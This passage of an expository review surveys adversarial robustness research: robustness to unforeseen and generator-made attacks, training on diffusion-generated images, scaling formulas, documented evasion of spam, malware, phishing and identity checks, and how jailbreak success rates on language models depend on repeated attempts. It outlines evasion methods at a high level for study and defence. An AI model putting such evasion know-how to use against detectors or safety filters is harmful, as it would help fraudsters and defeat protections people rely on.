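| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and Euclidean together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training with a modest ℓ∞ budget tripled the score on the other attacks. At larger budgets that score fell, while the ℓ∞ score kept rising for a while. An evaluator who looked only at ℓ∞ attacks would have preferred the 16-level network to the 4-level one, although the 16-level network was worse against the six other attacks. Training against both norms at once took twice as much computation as Euclidean training and improved the score by only 0.2 points.

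In an expanded version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) moved to the full ImageNet and a new set of eight attacks. Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that turns a photograph x and a list of numbers δ into an altered photograph, and PGD searches for the most harmful δ within a limit. One attack overlays rings like wood grain, and δ distorts the rings. Developers are not allowed to train on any of the eight attacks. Human judges checked that the altered images still showed the same thing as the originals.

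A ResNet-50 with ordinary training averaged 1.6 percent accuracy across the eight attacks. With ℓ∞ training, it had 38.9 percent accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations but averaged only 10.0 percent across the eight attacks. With Euclidean training, it had 34.1 percent accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations and averaged 13.9 percent across the eight attacks, so the network that was less robust to ℓ∞ perturbations was again more robust to the eight attacks.

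An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base had 58.0 percent accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations and averaged 22.3 percent on the eight attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a bigger network without adversarial training, classified no images correctly under ℓ∞ perturbations but had a similar average on the eight attacks, 19.2 percent. The larger network also trained on far more photographs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. But it shows that a classifier can have some robustness to unforeseen changes and none to tiny perturbations.

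This does not contradict the definitions, because none of the eight action spaces has to contain the ℓ∞ ball. The average also overstates both networks' robustness, since an attacker would pick the attack that works best. If the attacker could choose among ℓ∞ perturbations and the eight other attacks, accuracy would be zero for the larger network and at most 2.5 percent for the adversarially trained one, which is its accuracy against an attack that overlays coloured polygons.

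### Attacks that use a generator

All of these attacks alter a photograph. Kaufmann and colleagues avoided generative models because the changes those models make are hard to limit and the attacks can be unstable. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about generated images.

Dunn and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training generators to attack both a certified digit classifier and an ordinary one. Online workers assigned the intended digit to 80 percent of the images that fooled the certified classifier and 90 percent of those that fooled the ordinary one. When asked to pick out the generated image from a set of ten, the workers missed it 50 percent of the time for the certified classifier and 60 percent for the ordinary one. The generators therefore had to distort their digits somewhat more to fool the certified classifier, which is a small benefit of perturbation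 robustness. However, these figures don't measure how much harder the mistakes were to find.

Chen and colleagues tested eleven ImageNet classifiers on images from *NatADiff*, the attack by Collins and colleagues, and adversarial training made no visible difference. The four adversarially trained classifiers were about as accurate as the average of all eleven. This is weak evidence, because the images had been made to fool another classifier and nobody checked their labels.

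Xie and colleagues tested the same networks against both norm-bounded perturbations and a generative attack called GPGD, which alters an image by searching over a generator's latent codes. Each defence below was trained on five kinds of attack, including the two in the table.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, GPGD | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-100, GPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-AT (averages the losses) | 19.5% | 69.0% | 8.4% | 35.3% |
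| RAMP | 19.6% | 60.3% | 24.0% | 25.2% |
| MNG | 39.9% | 51.1% | 0.3% | 21.2% |
| TaFD (by Xie and colleagues) | 33.3% | 75.3% | 15.2% | 41.4% |

The best defence against ℓ∞ perturbations was never the best against GPGD. On CIFAR-10, MNG was about twice as accurate as Mean-AT under the ℓ∞ attack but 18 points less accurate under GPGD. This is partly because MNG classified only 82.8 percent of unmodified images correctly, compared with 92.1 percent for Mean-AT. But MNG also kept less of its clean accuracy under GPGD, 62 percent compared with 75 percent for Mean-AT. The link with clean accuracy is consistent with what Stutz and colleagues found, that mistakes on the data manifold become rarer as test error falls, while robustness to ordinary perturbations hardly changes.

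These defences were trained on GPGD, so the table shows how well a network can combine two kinds of robustness, not whether one produces the other. GPGD was also a weaker test because it used 10 steps, as in training, whereas the norm-bounded attacks used 100.

### Generated images as training data

There is much better evidence that training on generated images can make classifiers more robust to perturbations. Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 57.14 percent when trained only on the dataset's 50,000 photographs, and 65.87 percent when trained with extra photographs. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar gain from using generated images instead of the extra photographs.

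1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 photographs and used a diffusion model called DDPM that had learned from the same photographs.
2. They generated images with DDPM and labelled them with the ordinary classifier, which was right about 95.68 percent of the test photographs.
3. They adversarially trained a new classifier on a mixture of photographs and generated images.

Robust accuracy rose from 63.58 percent with 1 million generated training images to 66.10 percent with 100 million and longer training, slightly higher than with real photographs from other sources.

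Wang and colleagues used almost the same procedure but switched to EDM, a newer diffusion model. People cannot tell its images from DDPM's, but its FID is 1.97, compared with 3.17 for DDPM. The table shows robust accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255. Each row uses the same network design throughout.

| Dataset | No generated images | DDPM images, Gowal and colleagues | EDM images, Wang and colleagues |
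|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.14% | 66.10% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.03% | 33.49% | 42.67% |
| SVHN | 56.83% | 60.90% | 64.01% |
| TinyImageNet | 21.56% | 26.66% | 31.30% |

The number of generated images and the length of training also changed, so the better generator does not explain every improvement. On CIFAR-100, the DDPM result came from training with 1 million generated images and the EDM result from training with 50 million. The CIFAR-10 comparison is better evidence for the generator's effect, because Wang and colleagues used half as many generated images and still gained more than 4 points.

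On the full ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues found that generated images raised robust accuracy by less than one percentage point, from 44.44 to 45.30 percent with a budget of 4/255. Newer work has found larger gains. In 2026, Huang and colleagues added 4 million images from a recent diffusion model and raised the robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt network from 49.40 to 54.34 percent.

The CIFAR-10 generators were trained only on the classifier's training photographs, so they could not add information about the world. Matchev and colleagues made the same point about simulated collisions. The gain comes from making better use of the same photographs, because the generator's built-in assumptions let it produce plausible images that fall between them.

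A generator trained on additional photographs can help more. When Wang and colleagues used images from EDM trained only on TinyImageNet, the classifier's robust accuracy rose from 21.56 to 23.40 percent. With EDM trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy reached 31.30 percent. The classifier was trained equally long in both cases, but the share of generated images in each training batch was also higher in the second (80 percent instead of 60).

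### Why the training images need not match the data

Gowal and colleagues worked out when a classifier trained on generated images would be as robust as one trained on the true data distribution. If the classifier has limited capacity, two conditions are enough: the labels are correct for all realistic images, and the generator matches the data distribution. With unlimited capacity, the generator doesn't have to match. It is enough that

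- the labels are correct for all realistic images,
- every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing, and
- the generator never produces an unrealistic image that lies within the perturbation budget of a realistic one and has a different label.

An earlier paper, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), gave a looser version of these three conditions under the heading "Randomness is Enough". Gowal and colleagues changed the heading to "Randomness might be enough".

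Suppose that 90 percent of real stop signs are dry and 10 percent are snowy, but a generator makes 30 percent dry signs and 70 percent snowy ones. The wrong proportions do no harm to a large classifier that can learn to be robust on both kinds, because it will make no mistakes on either mixture. A small classifier that can be robust on only one kind will do best on the generated images if it is robust on snowy signs. Its robust accuracy on real signs is then 10 percent, whereas training on the true proportions would have given it 90 percent.

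A test set has stricter requirements than a training set because its proportions directly affect the score. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of dry signs and 50 percent of snowy ones. It scores 86 percent on the real signs, of which 10 percent are snowy, and 62 percent on the generated ones, of which 70 percent are snowy. Generated images can therefore be very useful for training but still not reliably replace photographs in a test.

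Gowal and colleagues showed that generated images can improve robustness even when they are a poor likeness of real photographs. For each CIFAR-10 class, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of the 5,000 training photographs and drew 100,000 images from it. The images were extremely blurry, with an FID of about 118. Replacing a fifth of each training batch with them raised a medium-sized network's robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points, to 55.37 percent.

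Better generators helped more, but a lower (better) FID did not always mean higher robust accuracy. Images from StyleGAN2, a GAN, had an FID of 2.57 and gave a robust accuracy of 58.17 percent, while images from DDPM had an FID of 3.15 and gave 60.73 percent. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to DDPM covering the real data more evenly, but the measured differences in coverage were small, and they warn that their distance measure is inaccurate.

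They also tested the theory on a known true distribution by treating images from the generator BigGAN as the real data. Only 1 percent of the training images came from BigGAN, and the rest were blurry random images. When that 1 percent covered all ten classes, the largest network's robust accuracy on new BigGAN images was 17.37 percentage points higher than the smallest network's. As the theory predicts, a large network could make up for a very distorted training set as long as no part of the true distribution was missing from it.

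Some developers deliberately distort the distribution of generated training images. For their smaller training sets, Wang and colleagues generated 5 million images and kept the 20 percent of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. This selection probably favours typical images over unusual ones, but their large CIFAR-10 network trained on it still reached 65.54 percent, close to the earlier record set with 100 million DDPM images.

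### How far more images can go

To find out how much further this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images. They varied the generator and the number of denoising steps to produce datasets with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which can be written as

L = A/N^α + B·(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E·(1 + FID)^η,

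where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither affects the third. Worse images increase the second and third terms.

Image quality also affects how developers should use more computation. With ten times the computation and the worst images, it is best to make the network about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as many images. With images from one of the best generators, the network should be 3.6 times as large and the number of images 2.7 times as high, because each additional image helps more.

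These results helped Bartoldson and colleagues raise the CIFAR-10 record from 71.07 to 73.71 percent, using 300 million generated images. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Human performance is also about 90 percent, because some attacked images no longer show the original object. The team estimates that reaching it would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. This prediction is fragile because it goes so far beyond the data, and it assumes that training methods do not improve.

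The formula seems to conflict with the theory by Gowal and colleagues. The formula implies that poor images harm robustness however large the network is, whereas the theory implies that a large enough network can overcome them if coverage and labels are good. Both could be right if poor generators also leave out some kinds of image or produce images with wrong labels, which FID does not measure separately.

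Huang and colleagues also doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help, citing earlier evidence that such images are easier to classify than the original photographs. In their own tests, a network trained with generated images needed 11 directions in its feature space to keep 99 percent of its clean accuracy, compared with 14 for a network trained without them. They suggest that the images help by concentrating what the network learns into fewer, more general features, but leave this for future work.

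### Using the diffusion model's own features

A diffusion model's internal representations of images can also help. Huang and colleagues add a little noise to a training photograph, feed it to a diffusion model whose weights are fixed, and record the activations of one of its middle layers. The classifier processes an attacked version of the same photograph. An extra term in the training loss decreases as the classifier's features, after passing through a small additional network, become more similar to the recorded activations. The trained classifier does not need the diffusion model, so it runs as fast as before.

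The gains are modest but consistent, even when the classifier already trains on generated images. With the extra term, the most robust networks reached 72.03 percent on CIFAR-10 (up from 71.31 without it), 37.43 percent on CIFAR-100 (up from 36.52) and 56.42 percent on ImageNet (up from 54.34) at the standard ℓ∞ budgets.

In these tests, adding the features also improved accuracy under attacks using a norm that the classifiers had not trained on. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without generated images, accuracy rose by 2.4 points under ℓ∞ attacks and by 3.8 points under Euclidean ones. On ImageNet, the ConvNeXt network gained 2.1 and 4.1 points, respectively. The effect on accuracy under generative attacks could be different.

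Features from a network of the same design that was trained to classify noisy images lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy from 63.35 to 62.62 percent, while the diffusion model's features raised it to 64.09 percent. Learning to generate images apparently produces useful features that learning to classify noisy images does not.

In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) had trained a small classifier directly on such features, without any adversarial training. Their best CIFAR-10 version scored 56 percent under AutoAttack but only 44.38 percent under APGD. AutoAttack includes APGD, an improved version of PGD, so the true AutoAttack score on the same images cannot be higher than 44.38 percent. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion".

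The likely cause is that the classifier adds random noise to each image before extracting features, which makes the gradient unreliable. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially under an evaluation designed for randomised defences. When they fixed the noise, diffusion features still resisted very small perturbations better than an ordinary network did, but they were much less robust than adversarially trained networks at the usual perturbation budgets.

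### Training on generated attacks

Most of these methods use generated images as extra starting points for small perturbations. Developers can also train a classifier on images generated specifically to fool it. PUAT, one such defence in Xie and colleagues' comparison, trains on attack images from a GAN.

On CIFAR-10, PUAT had 31.5 percent accuracy under GPGD, a generative attack it had not trained on. The four defences in the earlier table, which had trained on GPGD, scored between 51.1 and 75.3 percent. Training on one generator's attacks thus gave PUAT limited protection against another's. PUAT had 25.5 percent accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations but only 1.2 percent under a colour attack. The comparison with the other defences may be unfair to PUAT, because Xie and colleagues could barely get it to work on TinyImageNet, where it labelled only 2 percent of unmodified images correctly.

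An attacker who knows about the defence can retrain the generator, as Dunn and colleagues did. Their classifier needed only about 19,000 images (300 training steps with 64 images each) to learn to resist the fixed generator of Song and colleagues. After training on 2.4 million attack images from 30 rounds of retrained generators, the classifier still misclassified more than 80 percent of the newest generator's images.

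Adversarial training inside a norm ball, by contrast, does improve accuracy against new perturbations. Part of the difference may come from the training schedule. PGD training recomputes the attack against the current classifier at every step, while Dunn and colleagues finished training the classifier against one generator before training the next. Alternating between the two more often might produce a stronger defence, although they think an attacker with so few restrictions is unlikely to run out of new images.

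The 80 percent probably overstates the classifier's mistakes, because nobody checked the labels in this experiment. Workers had rejected 20 percent of the images that fooled the certified classifier. The share could be higher for a classifier trained on millions of attacks, since the easiest remaining way to produce an apparent error may be to draw a bad digit. Training on such images also weakens the defence. If a fifth of the 80,000 images in each round were mislabelled, the classifier would have trained on 16,000 wrong labels each time.

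## What attackers of deployed systems do

Dunn and colleagues imagined an attacker who trains a new generator whenever the classifier improves. People who attack spam filters, malware detectors and identity checks seem to use much simpler methods, but many still make their inputs from scratch. The table lists each documented case under the closest of the five action spaces.

| Case | Closest action space | Starting point | Who has to be fooled | Who did it |
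|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages changed for a contest | Indistinguishable perturbation | Ten assigned pages | Detectors | Contestants |
| Pirated pay-per-view video | Content-preserving perturbation | The broadcast | Copyright filter | Real attackers |
| Phishing pages on the web | Non-suspicious input | None, but the page imitates a brand's | Detector and victim | Real attackers |
| Image spam | Content-constrained input | None | Spam filter | Real attackers |
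| Malware | Content-constrained input | The attacker's choice | Malware detector | Real attackers and researchers |
| Domain names for malware | Unconstrained input, within the rules for domain names | None | Detector | Real attackers; researchers used a GAN |
| Masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures | Unconstrained input | The attacker's choice, or none | Identity check | Real attackers |

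The only case in which the change had to be invisible is a contest whose rules demanded it.

### Spam, pirated video and malware

How visible an attack can be depends on who sees it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that viewers of a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side. Recipients of image spam aren't, but the spammer only needs them to read the advertisement.

Spammers and filter developers also take turns. If a spammer's method ignores the filter, its messages follow a fixed distribution. A developer who moves second then has a significant advantage, because they can collect some of the messages and train the filter on them. If the spammer adapts each batch to the current filter, the filter has no fixed distribution to learn. Robust accuracy in a norm ball measures how well a defender does when they must move first and withstand every perturbation in the ball.

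Malware authors have to keep their programs working. A malware classifier usually works on a list of features x = φ(z) computed from the program z. For example, x might contain a 1 for each permission an Android app requests and a 0 for each one it does not. An attacker who knows the classifier can work out which entries of x to change, but then needs a working program with those features, which may not exist. Editing the code to change one feature often changes others too.

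Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, replaced the norm ball with four constraints that any such attack should state:

- which changes the attacker can make automatically,
- what the altered program must still do,
- whether it looks plausible to an analyst who inspects it by hand, and
- whether it survives processing that involves no machine learning, such as the removal of unused code.

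No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence through a set of automated tests that compare the two. If an altered piece of malware passes them all, it still counts as malware. The evaluator therefore needs no human judges and no limit on the size of the change.

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" used 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018 to show that altered malware could evade DREBIN, a well-known classifier, and a hardened version of it. The method produced thousands of altered apps automatically, at a few minutes each on average, and the paper concluded that criminals could realistically offer this as a service. These results come from researchers' experiments, not from an attack in the wild.

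Companies don't always expect a statistical malware detector to stop a determined malware author. Gilmer and colleagues describe detectors that target known malware from unsophisticated attackers, or that send suspicious programs to the right expert. Such a detector can be useful even if someone who studied it could evade it.

### Domain names invented by a program

Some attackers used generators before neural networks were good at generating anything. Malware on an infected computer has to contact the attacker, and if it always used the same domain name, defenders would block that domain. Many malware families therefore contain a domain generation algorithm, which turns a seed number into hundreds or tens of thousands of new domain names a day. The attacker can compute the same list from the seed and has to register only one of the names, so defenders have to block them all.

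The algorithms that malware uses to generate domain names are simple. The ramnit family computes names from a seed using multiplication, division and remainders, while the suppobox family joins two English words. The seed works like the latent code of a generative model, and the names are not perturbed versions of existing domain names.

Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016), in *DeepDGA*, built a GAN for the same purpose and trained it on the names of the million most popular websites. They also trained a separate detector on real names and on names from eleven generators, including their own. The detector used measures such as a name's length and ratio of vowels to consonants. It caught 48 percent of the GAN's names, but between 85 and 100 percent of the names from the ten algorithms used by actual malware.

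They also added the GAN's names to a detector's training data to see whether it would better detect malware families it had not seen. With the detector set to flag 1 percent of legitimate names by mistake, the ten detection rates listed in the paper average about 82 percent without the GAN's names and 83 percent with them. The paper prints averages of 68 and 70 percent, which don't match the individual rates, but the gain is small either way.

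The GAN generated domain names such as "laner" and "thellehm". Nobody can tell from the name "laner" whether it belongs to a criminal, because a legitimate company could register it too. The true label depends on who owns the name and what they do with it. Song and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example assumes that people can label an input by looking at it, which they can't do here. If the GAN had matched the distribution of real names perfectly, no detector that saw only the name could have done better than guessing.

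### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords, so it has to get past a detector and then convince a person. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) used such pages to find out whether criminals use the methods researchers study. A public database of more than 1,600 AI failures had been little help, since a search for "evasion" returned two reports and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

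Researchers worked with a security company whose detector uses several image classifiers to compare web pages with those of known brands. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages aimed at the 40 most targeted domains. It gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them, which went to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. Most of the detector's uncertainty therefore came from ordinary changes in the inputs rather than evasion.

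All 100 pages relied on simple tricks. The company's name appeared in an unusual style on 25 of them, the logo was blurred on 23, and images were cropped on 20. The paper counts 147 uses in total, so some pages combined tricks. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients, because an analyst cannot tell from a finished page how the attacker made it. The sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would miss any page that the detector confidently accepted as legitimate, which is the result an attacker with a good optimisation method would aim for. The study is good evidence that simple methods are common and partly successful, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

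Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether pages that get past a detector also fool people. They told their 470 participants that the study was about phishing. Each participant judged 15 screenshots, seven of them legitimate, from 15 well-known brands. For half of the participants, the other eight showed ordinary phishing pages. For the rest, four showed pages the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and four showed pages from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected.

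Participants spotted the real attackers' pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so any advantage those attackers gained against the detector was partly offset by fooling fewer victims. Three of the four laboratory alterations did not make pages easier to spot, but the fourth, adding typing errors, did. People tended to overlook a replaced background, even though it changes far more pixels than a few misspelt words. If a pixel norm tracked how noticeable a change is, the background would have stood out more than the errors.

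Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which the attackers did have a starting point, a set of ten phishing pages. Contestants had to change the pages' code so that seven detectors accepted them, without changing how the pages looked in a browser. Four teams got every page past every detector. The organisers ranked these teams by how many queries they had sent to the detectors, from 320 to 9,982.

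This ranking is a poor measure of effort. The winning team of two people made its last submission on day 42, after waiting to see how others did. The person in third place used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had automated them and probably spent little of its own time. Academic papers often judge attacks by the number of queries they need, but an attacker with plenty of computing power and little expertise might prefer the method that ranks last.

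### How close attackers get to the model

Evaluations usually give the attacker direct access to one classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, describe what a spammer on Facebook faces instead.

1. One layer of the system looks for automated behaviour, which blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time.
2. Another checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
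3. A further layer looks for unusual activity, such as posting much faster than ordinary users do.
4. Only then do classifiers examine the content of the post, for example for nudity or hate speech.

A spammer whose post fails usually can't tell which layer stopped it, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The content classifier's robust accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of the spammer's overall chances. It matters more for ordinary users who post forbidden material from their own accounts, because they do nothing that would trigger the first three layers.

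*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could see and do. Only 4.1 percent reported that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6 percent reported that outsiders had access to the inputs, with or without the model. These figures measure opportunity, not attacks, and the respondents were volunteers recruited mostly online.

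The survey also compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that attacks need.

| Number of queries | Respondents allowing it | Published black-box attacks needing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1 percent did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume a moderate number of queries, which companies rarely set as their limit. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher. Of the 44 percent of respondents who said their systems accept queries, more than half allow at least 1,000, enough for ten of the eleven attacks. The mismatch between research and practice is therefore smaller than it looks, at least for systems that, unlike Facebook's, do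 not block automated queries.

Optimised attacks can also matter when they target a single component. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* examines Gmail, where a model called Magika identifies each file's type and sends the file to a specialised malware detector. Magika is public, so a white-box attack on this part of the system is possible. Here too the attackers were researchers, who made adversarial examples that caused Gmail's malware service to send malware to an unsuitable detector, making the malware more likely to get through.

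*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. The paper describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks.

The lack of evidence may partly reflect what researchers have studied. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against those attacks, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, one in five tested a real system, 63 percent ran experiments on images, and only 5 percent considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where attackers are known to be active.

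### False faces at identity checks

The best-documented use of generated images against a deployed check is identity fraud. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020, the American face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks it ran for state employment agencies. People trying to claim unemployment benefits introduced during the pandemic wore masks, used deepfakes (generated or altered pictures and videos of a person) or showed pictures and videos of somebody else. NIST does not say how many of the attempts involved deepfakes.

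In 2022, according to federal prosecutors, a man from New Jersey used ID.me to verify fake driving licences while wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. His immediate aim was to fool an automated check, and his face only had to pass as that of the person whose identity he was using.

These attacks fit neither formal definition of an adversarial example well. If a fraudster holds a genuine photograph of the victim up to the camera and a face-recognition model identifies the victim, the model has labelled the picture correctly. The mistake is to conclude that the victim is present. The same picture should be accepted if the victim's own camera has just taken it and rejected if a fraudster submits it, so no human judge could tell the correct answer from the picture alone.

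A better generator makes this problem worse. Suppose its pictures of a person followed exactly the same distribution as that person's own selfies. A researcher could then use them like real photographs to test a face-recognition model, but a fraudster could also submit one, and a check based only on the picture could not detect the fraud. The same would be true of a generated photograph of a broken vase in a refund claim or a dented car in an insurance claim. Whether software or a clerk reviews the claim, the picture is false evidence, however realistic it is, because it does not record something that happened.

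### Inputs to language models

The user of a language model writes the whole input, and a harmful answer is a failure whatever that input was, so an evaluation has no original input to start from. Rando and colleagues explain that researchers attacking image classifiers, by contrast, needed a rule to keep a cat recognisable as a cat, because replacing it with a dog is not an interesting attack.

Results are harder to compare when attacks don't start from an original input. Without a shared limit such as a norm ball, two attacks on a language model may differ in both what they are allowed to do and how effective they are. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. For example, asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied produces harmful output but reveals no new weakness.

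An evaluator of a language model can choose a fixed list of requests that the model should refuse and report the share for which an attacker gets a harmful answer. That share depends heavily on how many times the attacker tries each request, so it means little unless the number of attempts is also reported. If each attempt is independent and succeeds 1 percent of the time, the attacker succeeds on about 63 percent of the requests after 100 attempts at each, and on more than 99 percent after 500.

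Searching for failures is also harder with text than with images, because text consists of discrete symbols, which makes gradients less useful, and "harmful" has no formula to optimise. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find worse failures than automated methods do. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that the model is robust, or only that its testers were less inventive than a future attacker. Evaluators must also check that the model is still useful, since one that refuses every request would get a perfect robustness score.

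Tests can also be hard to repeat. Companies often update their models without announcing it, and a product may include filters as well as the model. If an attack stops working, outsiders may not know whether the model has become more robust or the company has blocked only that attack.

### How NIST and the EU define adversarial inputs

NIST's taxonomy describes evasion attacks as ones that modify test samples to produce adversarial examples, which are similar to the originals, for instance according to a distance measure, but change the model's prediction. This definition fits perturbations of a given input, including those within a norm ball. It also fits altered malware if "similar" can mean that the program still does the same thing.

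NIST's list of real-world evasion attacks is broader than this definition. It includes the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues collected and the ID.me fraud, but a deepfake or a picture of another person isn't a modified version of a sample that the system had previously handled correctly. NIST classifies attacks on generative models separately, under headings such as direct prompting, so the definition's requirement of an original sample does not apply to language models.

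Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls "adversarial examples" or "model evasion". This wording closely resembles the definition that Gilmer and colleagues adopted. Neither requires the attacker to start from an original input or limits how much it can be changed, so the Act's wording covers all five action spaces, including images from a generator.

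The Act applies this broad definition to a limited set of systems. Its list of high-risk uses does not include spam filters, and its entry on biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be. Many of the attacks in the table therefore use adversarial inputs as the Act defines them, but they target systems that Article 15 may not cover.

Article 15 also does not specify which inputs a developer should test. A developer who reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack has tested one kind of attack that fits NIST's definition, but only a small part of what the Act's wording covers.
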